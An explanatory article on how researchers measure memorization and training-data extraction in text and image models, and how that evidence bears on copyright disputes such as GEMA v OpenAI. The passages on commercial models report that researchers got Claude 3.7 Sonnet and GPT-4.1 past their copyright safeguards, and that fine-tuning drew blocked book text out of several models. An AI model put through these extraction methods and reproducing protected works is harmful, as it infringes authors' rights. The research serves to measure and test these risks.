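# Memorization and training data extraction as evidence in AI copyright disputes

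## What memorization is and how it was first shown in text and image models

Generative AI models are trained on very large collections of existing works to produce text, images, music or video. Most of their output matches no single work in the collection, but sometimes a model reproduces a training item, such as a news article, a photograph or a page of a novel, almost unchanged. Researchers call the property that makes this possible "memorization". Their first experiments on memorization were about privacy, but lawyers on both sides of copyright cases now cite them.

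Memorization bears on three legal questions. If a model holds a near-exact copy of a book, the model may count as a copy, which would engage the owner's reproduction right (the exclusive right to make copies). If the model outputs a passage from the book, that output may also infringe. Either kind of copying may still be lawful under a defence, such as fair use in the United States or the text and data mining exception in the European Union. US courts decide fair use by weighing four statutory factors. The EU exception permits copies of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out.

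### How training sets the weights

A model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, that determine its outputs. These numbers are called weights or parameters, and training is the process that sets them.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives the start of a document and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then nudges the weights so that the token that really does come next gets a higher probability. For a document of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and weights $\theta$, training lowers the quantity

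$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_i$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the true next token. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the best possible solution to this task is to memorize the right continuation of every opening in the training set. Very large training sets keep models from doing so wholesale.

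Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The training program mixes random noise $\varepsilon$ into an image $x$ to get $x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $a_t$ falls from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The model estimates the noise, and the program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate. To generate an image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A text-to-image model also takes in a caption, which steers the result.

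*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) described diffusion models as "explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set", in contrast to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design whose image generator never receives the training pictures directly. The phrase later appeared in a court filing, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's authors, responded in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025). He explained that reconstruction is the mathematical objective of the training procedure, and that nobody builds a diffusion model to recover the training set.

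### Four terms

A model has memorized a training item when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that item from the model by any means, including prompting it or analyzing its weights. Regurgitation is the narrower case in which the model outputs the copy, whether or not the user intended it to. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to cause.

If a model has memorized a newspaper article, a user who asks about the events it covers might get five paragraphs of the article word for word. This is called regurgitation. If a lawyer enters the opening sentence to see whether the model will produce the rest, and it does, this is called extraction. The company could then add a filter that blocks any output matching the article. This would stop extraction through the chatbot, but the model would still have the article memorized, because anyone with the weights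 could run it without the filter.

Extraction is therefore evidence of memorization, and a failed extraction is weak evidence against it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls memorization a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs. Inferring memorization from extraction requires two safeguards. The matching text has to be too long to be a coincidence, and researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. The prompt must also not supply that text. If a user types "Repeat after me" and then the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a chatbot that repeats the sentence has only followed an instruction.

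### The GPT-2 experiment

Before 2020 many researchers assumed that large language models memorized very little, because the models did not overfit, meaning that they predicted new text almost as well as their training text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, for example, had a loss only about 10% lower on its training text than on other text.

Carlini and colleagues tested the assumption on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. OpenAI had published the model but not the data, so the researchers could not tune their search to known answers. The researchers generated 200,000 samples in each of three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and from the first 5 to 10 tokens of unrelated web pages.

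The hard part was picking out memorized text from 600,000 samples. The probability a model assigns to a text is a poor guide on its own, since GPT-2 also assigned high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to repetitions of "I love you". Most of the team's six ranking scores therefore compared GPT-2's probability with another measure of how predictable the text was, such as the probability from a smaller GPT-2 model or how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. Text that had a high probability under GPT-2 but compressed poorly was a good candidate for memorization.

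The team took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations of three generation methods and six ranking methods. Four team members searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 (33.5%) were distinct memorized items. In the best combination, which used web-page openings as prompts and ranked the results with the compression program, 67% of candidates were memorized.

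Little of the text in the 604 items was literature. The largest categories were news (109 items), log files and error reports (79), and licences, terms of use and copyright notices (54). These items were a very small part of what such models memorize. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports more than 30 million distinct memorized 50-token sequences from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model about four times the size of GPT-2.

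### What makes a model memorize more

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, moved from showing that memorization happens to measuring what drives it. They used the GPT-Neo family, four models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights, whose training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called The Pile, is public. That let them prompt each model with the real opening of a training passage and check whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. (Fifty tokens averaged only 25 words here; The Pile contains computer code as well as prose.)

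A tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points. The rate was also higher for passages that recurred more often in the training data and for longer prompts. The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. An audit that uses only short prompts can therefore miss text that longer ones would reveal.

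To test whether bigger models were simply better at guessing, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its score did not rise with model size. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The gap between the two families therefore reflects memorization, and the 6% is roughly what good prediction achieves without it.

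The team deliberately over-sampled repeated passages, so the 33% and 65% figures do not describe The Pile as a whole. From a random sample, the team estimated that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable, excluding passages that GPT-2 could also complete.

The pattern was less clear in other model families. T5 models, which learn by filling in gaps in a text, memorized far less than GPT-Neo models of similar size. OPT models were trained on data that overlaps with The Pile, but the one with 66 billion weights reproduced less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or the difference in data explained this. Removing duplicates from the training data cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that occurred fewer than 35 times, but made no difference for those that occurred more than about 100 times, probably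 because the clean-up had missed some copies. The finding that bigger models memorize more therefore applies to models trained in the same way on the same data, and can't be used to rank one company's product against another's.

### Extracting photographs from Stable Diffusion

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested whether image models also memorize training data, in an experiment that courts usually call the Carlini study. They mainly tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model with 890 million weights, trained on 160 million images.

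The team first looked for images that recur in the training data, because these are far more likely to be memorized. Comparing 160 million images pixel by pixel was not feasible, so the team used CLIP, a network that condenses an image into a short list of numbers, and looked for images with similar lists. It kept the 350,000 most-duplicated images and used their captions as prompts.

The team generated 500 images for each caption, 175 million in all, each from different random noise. Different noise should produce different pictures, so the team flagged a group as probably memorized if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to one another. Plain grey backgrounds made unrelated pictures look alike, so the team divided each image into 16 tiles and judged each pair of images by the tile that matched worst.

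Only then did the originals come in. The team measured the distance between a flagged image $a$ and the training image $b$ as

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2 / d}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, so that 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum. Under a threshold of 0.15, it counted 94 extracted images. Looking through the 1,000 top-ranked generations by eye brought the total to 109. (The paper puts the addition at 13, which would make 107, but 109 is the figure that court filings repeat.) The best-known case is a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which came back from her name alone at a distance of 0.031. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file changes it by about 0.02.

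The test was strict enough to exclude some recognizable likenesses. Stable Diffusion produced a recognizable Barack Obama when asked for a photograph of him, but the image did not count as memorized because its distance from every training image was more than 0.3.

Of the extracted images, 58% showed a person and 17% a product for sale. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice restricting their use, and another 61% had no such notice but may still have been protected. Most had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because the team had focused its search on duplicated images.

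Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. It also reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, each of which appeared there only once. The same search on Stable Diffusion, covering 10,000 unusual images, found none. The team also trained its own diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a research set of 50,000 tiny pictures, and recovered 1,280 of them. After the team removed 5,275 near-duplicates and retrained, it still recovered 986. In a separate comparison of ready-made CIFAR-10 models, two diffusion models yielded 232 and 301 training images per million generations, while five GANs yielded between 49 and 150.

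### Why these counts are not copying rates

Lawyers for one AI company divided the 109 copies by 175 million generated images, which makes copying look extremely rare. Carlini objects that the 175 million are 500 repetitions of the same 350,000 trials, so the denominator should be 350,000. That gives about one in 3,200, which is not a rate of copyright infringement either. The 350,000 were the most-duplicated images, so the figure probably overstates the risk for an ordinary training image. But the pixel test misses copies that a person would recognize at once, and copyright law does not require a pixel-level match.

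These counts are lower bounds on what the models memorized, partly because the research was about privacy. A privacy researcher needs to prove that leaks happen, and after the first few hundred examples, another adds little. The GPT-2 total stopped at 604 because people had checked only 1,800 candidates by hand. Carlini adds that the team was looking for faces and personal details, not art or literature. A search designed around copyright might have found a much higher rate, but the team didn't run one.

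### Newer image models

Developers responded by removing duplicates from their training data. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found 71 exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1 and at most 4 in Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on deduplicated data. But version 2 still produced 21 "template" copies, which reproduce a picture except for one variable region. Typical sources are shop photographs that show the same room with many different carpets. A duplicate filter treats these as different pictures, so the model trains on the same room many times. The commercial generator Midjourney v4 produced 2 exact and 8 template copies in a manual test of about 100 prompts.

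Looser measures can reverse the ranking. In the benchmark *MMDT* (2025), which also scores similarity of content, Stable Diffusion 2 shows the most memorization of the text-to-image models compared. Six open models in the benchmark also tend to reproduce the Getty Images watermark, which is a form of copying, though not of any one photograph.

Stronger prompts extract more memorized images, just as they extract more memorized text. *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* (2024) reports that SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, produced near-copies of training images when given versions with large parts masked out. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues studied generators that build a picture token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. When given the first part of training images, the largest model tested, VAR-d30, completed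 698 of them almost exactly, while two others completed 36 and 5. These totals are not comparable with the 109 from Stable Diffusion, because those prompts contained only captions.

Developers can also steer a model away from a memorized picture while it generates, but this leaves the copy in the weights. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) compared such methods on exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and template copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0. One method, which reduces the model's attention to the end of the caption, worked well on the exact copies but did the same as or worse than other existing methods on the template copies. Commercial generators are harder to test because finding memorized images generally requires captions or access to the training set, and outsiders do not have the training set for closed systems such as Midjourney.

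## How much of a book a language model can reproduce, and how to test it

The experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo measured memorization across a whole training set. A copyright claim usually concerns one work, and an average over millions of documents is weak evidence of how much of that work a model memorized. Researchers have since begun to test individual books, one model at a time.

### Extraction probability

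A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a memorized passage on one try and something else on the next. A test that records only whether a single attempt succeeded misses this variation. Jamie Hayes and other researchers proposed instead measuring the extraction probability, the chance that a model given a passage's opening generates the exact continuation in one try. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to books.

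If the opening has $a$ tokens and the continuation has 50, the extraction probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token:

$$p = \prod_{i=a+1}^{a+50} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Small differences per token have a large effect on the product. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, $p$ is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, $p$ is only about 0.005, or one in 200. Someone who tries $n$ times gets the passage at least once with probability

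$$1-(1-p)^n$$

so a passage with $p = 0.01$ needs about 230 tries for a 90% chance of success.

The tester can calculate the probability of the passage without making those tries, by running the known text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Companies that offer a model only through a chatbot or programming interface usually don't disclose the token probabilities.

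### Two hundred books and 14 open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 to include popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

For each book, the team took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability of extracting the other 50. It then moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated the calculation until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. The team made the windows overlap heavily because outsiders rarely know where the training program cut a book into sequences, and a passage may be easier to extract from one starting point than from another.

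The team counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation. Raising the threshold shows how much of the book the model reproduces with higher probability.

| Model | Book | Coverage at $p \geq 1\%$ | Coverage at $p \geq 10\%$ | Coverage at $p \geq 50\%$ |
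|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

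All three models trained on both the Harry Potter book and *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the Harry Potter book was about 96.3%, but no model memorized much of *Sandman Slim*. The *Sandman Slim* result was more typical, since Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B each had coverage below 2% for most of the 200 books.

A model can have a low average across books and still have memorized one of them in full. Llama 3.1 70B completed only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Within the Llama family, newer models typically memorized more of a book than older ones of similar size,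 although all were trained on Books3.

A model can have memorized a book even if a test finds low coverage. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For other books, coverage barely changed with longer prompts.

To check for false positives, the team ran negative controls, which apply the same test to text that the model cannot have memorized. It tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one of them, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations counted as extracted. Apart from these, the most probable of about 62,000 continuations had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. The team also tested Phi 4, a model that had not trained on whole copyrighted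 books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 completed only a few passages, including quotations from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech, which it had probably learned from other sources.

Coverage of 96% does not mean that a user could read the book through the model, because the test supplies a genuine 50-token opening each time. Anyone assembling the book this way would already need about half of it. The team therefore tried a harder task with Llama 3.1 70B and the Harry Potter book. They started the model with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using a search method that looks for the most probable continuation instead of picking tokens at random. The model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score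 of 0.992 out of 1. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, unrepresentative of most of the books they tested.

### Commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to answer questions, not to continue a text, and add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted works. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model a short opening from a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request, but the researchers first had to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 past their safeguards.

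An exact comparison would be too strict for an output of tens of thousands of words, where one changed word would break a match. Ahmed and colleagues instead measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that the output reproduces in long, almost exact blocks. Their program finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in both texts. It joins runs separated by at most two words, drops blocks shorter than 20 words, and joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words. Only blocks with at least 100 matching words count. If these contain $m$ matching words and the book has $|B|$ words, then

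$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

The measure ignores the words in the gaps and can miss passages that the model produces out of order, so it tends to undercount. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Cost of the continuation requests (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 119.97 |
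| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model and reported the run that extracted the most, so the table does not rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1's low score of 4.0% still amounts to about 3,200 words of the book. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, and starting from later chapters could extract more memorized text.

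The team tried to extract 13 books, most of which it chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of each of four books: the Harry Potter book, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are in the public domain in the United States. Most attempts to extract the copyrighted books gave a recall of 10% or less.

The negative control was a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue its opening, so the team never reached the stage that produces long outputs. This makes the control less informative than the ones for open-weight models, especially because all four models also failed at that stage on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3. The length of the matching blocks is a stronger safeguard against false positives, since chance does not produce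 thousands of matching words in order. The measure also excludes imitation. GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and similar events but different wording, and scored exactly 0%.

Newer models have since replaced all four. The results show what those versions could reproduce in 2025, but they don't establish what a current product can reproduce.

### The dispute over fine-tuned models

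Some developers let customers fine-tune a commercial model, which means training it further on their own examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text from books that its safeguards otherwise block. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of passages from 81 books not included in the fine-tuning examples. For some books, the pooled outputs covered 85–90% of the text. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, which they could not have learned from the fine-tuning examples.

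Some single outputs contain exact passages of hundreds of words, the longest about 460, and Cooper accepts these as genuine extraction. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of memorized text in commercial models. The objections, published in September 2026, concern the 85–90% figure and how Liu and colleagues calculated it.

They generated 100 outputs for each passage and compared every output with the whole book. After removing five-word strings that also appeared in the summary, they counted any run of five or more matching words as covered. They then pooled the matches from all the outputs.

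Cooper mainly objects that five words are far too few, when the usual minimum is about 37. A capable model will produce many short phrases that also occur in a given book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched its own passage for more than 20 words.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often short matches occur without memorization. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training period of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and 5,000 from entries dated after it. Given a 50-token opening, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, measured on the later passages, was 1.84%, so good prediction alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions.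 For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the 0.04% was text that the model had probably seen. These tests allowed one attempt at one continuation, whereas comparing 100 outputs with every part of a book creates many more opportunities for a chance match.

Cooper also argues that the prompts may leak the text. A detailed summary supplies names, events and distinctive words in their original order, and a capable model could combine some of them the way the author did. Removing exact five-word overlaps does not prevent this. If a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk to the marsh, a model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized the sentence.

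A negative control could show how much coverage comes from chance and leakage together. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure, including the fine-tuning and the summaries, on books published after the models' training. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on synthetic stories and tested them on the same older books. They describe the extraction as near zero, but GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper points out that 19.4% on the same measure cannot count as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

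The last objection is cost, which affects whether anyone would use the method to get a book. The study did not report its costs, but Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500. The outputs are also scattered fragments, and a user would need the original book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order.

A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* bears on these objections, although it does not cite Cooper's critique or reply to it directly. It breaks coverage down by match length. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, matches of 50 or more words cover 68.9% of the book. These matches are well above the usual minimum length, so the case for extensive memorization of *Coraline* does not rest on five-word phrases.

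The revision also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Comparing pairs of unrelated books gave an average of 0.90%, and comparing a book with outputs the models wrote for an unrelated book gave 11.10%. Coverage in the main experiments averaged 35.24% when the fine-tuning used the same author and 48.54% when it used a different one. Chance matches therefore cannot explain most of that coverage, but 11% is still substantial. This control does not test for leakage either, because the models generated the outputs from summaries of the other book.

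To test for leakage, Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that shared more words with the original passage led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlations were all close to zero. This is good evidence that leakage does not explain the longest matches, but weaker evidence about the many short ones, which also count towards coverage. The long passages and the *Coraline* result are therefore much stronger evidence than the headline figure of 85–90%, and a test on unseen books would still be needed to measure how inflated that figure is.

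### What a valid test of one work needs

A valid test needs a control that goes through exactly the same procedure as the disputed work. Cooper and colleagues show why, using a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. With this method, Llama 2 13B produced both a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The model could not have memorized Brunson's remark, so the method's success with the Gretzky quotation is not evidence that the model memorized it, although it may well have.

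For a book, the best control is usually a book by the same author published after the model's training. The tester scores every passage in both books and uses the control's highest score as the threshold the disputed book must exceed. Before scoring, the tester needs to check the control for quotations the model may have seen in training. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. Leaving such quotations in would set the threshold too high and hide real memorization.

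After removing them, Cooper and colleagues found that the threshold for counting text as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B was between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the book. The model had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and effectively none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. One control book cannot establish an exact error rate, so the team also raised the threshold by a factor of 100,000. The memorized share of *The Da Vinci Code* was still 55.6%.

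The tester also has to report how many attempts extraction would take, because a passage can be memorized and still be practically impossible to extract. At a probability of $10^{-21}$, a 95% chance of success requires about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* was 12.3% for exact matches and 18.7% for near-exact ones. These smaller figures are relevant to what a user could get out of the model, while the 68.5% figure is relevant to whether the model contains a copy.

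Good controls are not always available. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester would have to use other recent mysteries and make a weaker claim. Short works such as song lyrics are also hard to test because they contain few separate passages of 37 words. Shorter matches can together support a claim of memorization, but only if the tester has measured how often comparable unseen texts produce them.

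Even a valid positive result does not show where the developer got the text. A model can learn a famous passage from websites that quote it, as Phi 4 probably did. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages they had extracted. About 90% of those longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. Of their 81 test books, 80 were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. That makes training on complete copies likely, but proving it would require the developer's own records.

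## Whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works it memorized

If a court treats a model as a copy of a book it memorized, the developer could infringe the reproduction right by keeping the model on a server, even if no user receives a passage. If the model's weights are public, anyone who downloads them would also be making a copy of the book.

### The argument

The argument runs as follows:

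1. People can obtain a substantial part of the work from the model, and neither chance nor the prompt explains this.
2. The work must therefore be fixed in the weights.
3. An object that holds a work in any form from which a machine can render it is legally a copy.
4. The model is therefore a copy of the work.

The tests described above assess whether people can obtain the work. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defends the other steps under US law.

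Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a memorized work is fixed in the model because the text has nowhere else to come from. The economist Tyler Cowen had mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI by saying that a toothpick infringes too, since anyone who measures it precisely enough and converts the number into English can find the day's lead article. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that this method can find any text, so the information comes from the measuring instructions, not the toothpick. A language model, by contrast, reproduces only some works, and it can add text that the prompt did not contain. For example, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the Harry Potter book when prompted with a few words and chapter headings, which could not have supplied the other 300 pages.

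The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known ..." and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. The storage format is therefore irrelevant. A PDF, like a trained model, is a long list of numbers that nobody can read without software. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, partly because people could not read them as sheet music, but Congress brought the rolls under copyright the next year. EU law is similarly broad, with a reproduction right that covers copying "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part".

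Cooper and Grimmelmann allow that a model can memorize a work without infringing copyright, because the work may be in the public domain, or the developer may have a licence or a fair use defence. They think fair use is a better way to excuse such a model than denying that it contains a copy.

### Objections and replies

AI companies often say that a model's weights hold only statistical patterns. Anthropic, for example, told a US court that its Claude models store correlations drawn from texts, not the texts themselves. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a pattern can be very general or very specific. That "regarded" follows "widely" in the opening of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* is a pattern, and a model that learns enough patterns like this has learned the novel.

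In a more careful version of this objection, the legal scholar Oren Bracha argues that training extracts unprotected "meta-information" about works, and that physical copying done only for this purpose falls outside copyright. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that if the weights held only meta-information, nothing would explain why the author's exact words reappear. Bracha also argues that the law should tolerate stored expression where a model needs it to learn unprotected patterns. This second argument is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how much memorization useful models need, which researchers have not settled.

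Models do not divide their capacity equally among training works, so a model too small to store all of them can still store some. This limits another objection, that models are too small to contain their training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, has fewer than six weights per training image, which is a good reason to doubt that it stores every image, but not that it memorized a particular photograph. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare a model to a picture that is blurred in most places and sharp in a few. They cite an estimate that verbatim training text takes up about 10% of the capacity of GPT-Neo 6B.

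A different objection is that the user's prompt makes the copy. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) points out that researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by entering other passages of the book. A PDF reader needs no such prompt, because it decodes any PDF in a standard way. The paper compares a model to an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has. That file contains all the information in the original but arguably isn't a copy. The paper also mentions a deleted file that a specialist could still reconstruct from the hard drive.

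How well these comparisons fit depends on the prompt. Anyone who knows a song can type its title, so a title is nothing like a secret key. If a model produces a passage only after a long exact quotation and thousands of attempts, the comparison with the deleted file fits much better.

A model can contain a work even if it reproduces that work only some of the time. Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise keeps the coin. The jukebox still contains the record. They accept that some minimum probability is necessary, because a monkey at a typewriter also has a tiny chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities*.

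### A narrower test

Cooper later returned to the question with Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits, in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). They say that the statute and earlier cases give little guidance on how to treat an object that may or may not produce a work. They predict that, under current law, US courts will most likely treat a model as containing a copy only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They find this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

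The choice of test matters for a book like *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more of it than a user could expect to extract in 100,000 attempts per passage. On Cooper and Grimmelmann's broad reading, all the memorized text is evidence of a copy. On the narrower test, even the extractable text may not be enough, because extraction that takes 100,000 attempts is hardly straightforward. The Harry Potter book is a much easier case under either test.

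Under the narrower test, a model could also become a copy without any change to its weights if someone discovers a simpler way to extract a book. The broader reading avoids this awkward result because the statutory phrase "later developed" covers methods of reading a copy that nobody has invented yet.

### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court ruled on this question on November 11, 2025, in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in recognizable form in response to simple requests for them.

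The court compared the outputs with the originals and found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It relied as well on computer-science research showing that language models can memorize training data. It concluded that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, and that fixing them in the weights as probabilities was a reproduction. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the users' simple prompts had not determined the wording.

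OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception, but the court held that the exception covers only copies needed for analysis, such as those a developer makes when assembling a training set. A lyric that stays in the finished model does not serve any further analysis, and it interferes with the songwriter's ability to profit from the work.

The output is fairly strong evidence of memorization here, because a request that names a song does not supply its words. It is stronger for several verses than for a line or two, which could match by chance. The judgment was not final when issued, and OpenAI could appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

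### GEMA v Suno

On July 31, 2026, the same chamber applied its reasoning to music in GEMA's case against Suno, whose generator turns a short text prompt into a song. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". This time GEMA claimed only the music, not the lyrics. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, Suno did not dispute that it had trained its models on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, including the six compositions.

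GEMA submitted 338 prompts, each containing a song's lyrics, its title and a style tag, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. It entered identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the resemblance by entering the full lyrics. The court replied that lyrics affect which syllables fall on stressed beats, but the same words can fit many different tunes, so if the original melody appeared in the output, it must have come from the model.

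The court distinguished open-ended prompts, which leave the disputed content to the model, from steering prompts, which push the model towards that content. By this standard, GEMA's prompts were open-ended. They would have been much weaker evidence in a claim about the lyrics, because GEMA had supplied the lyrics itself.

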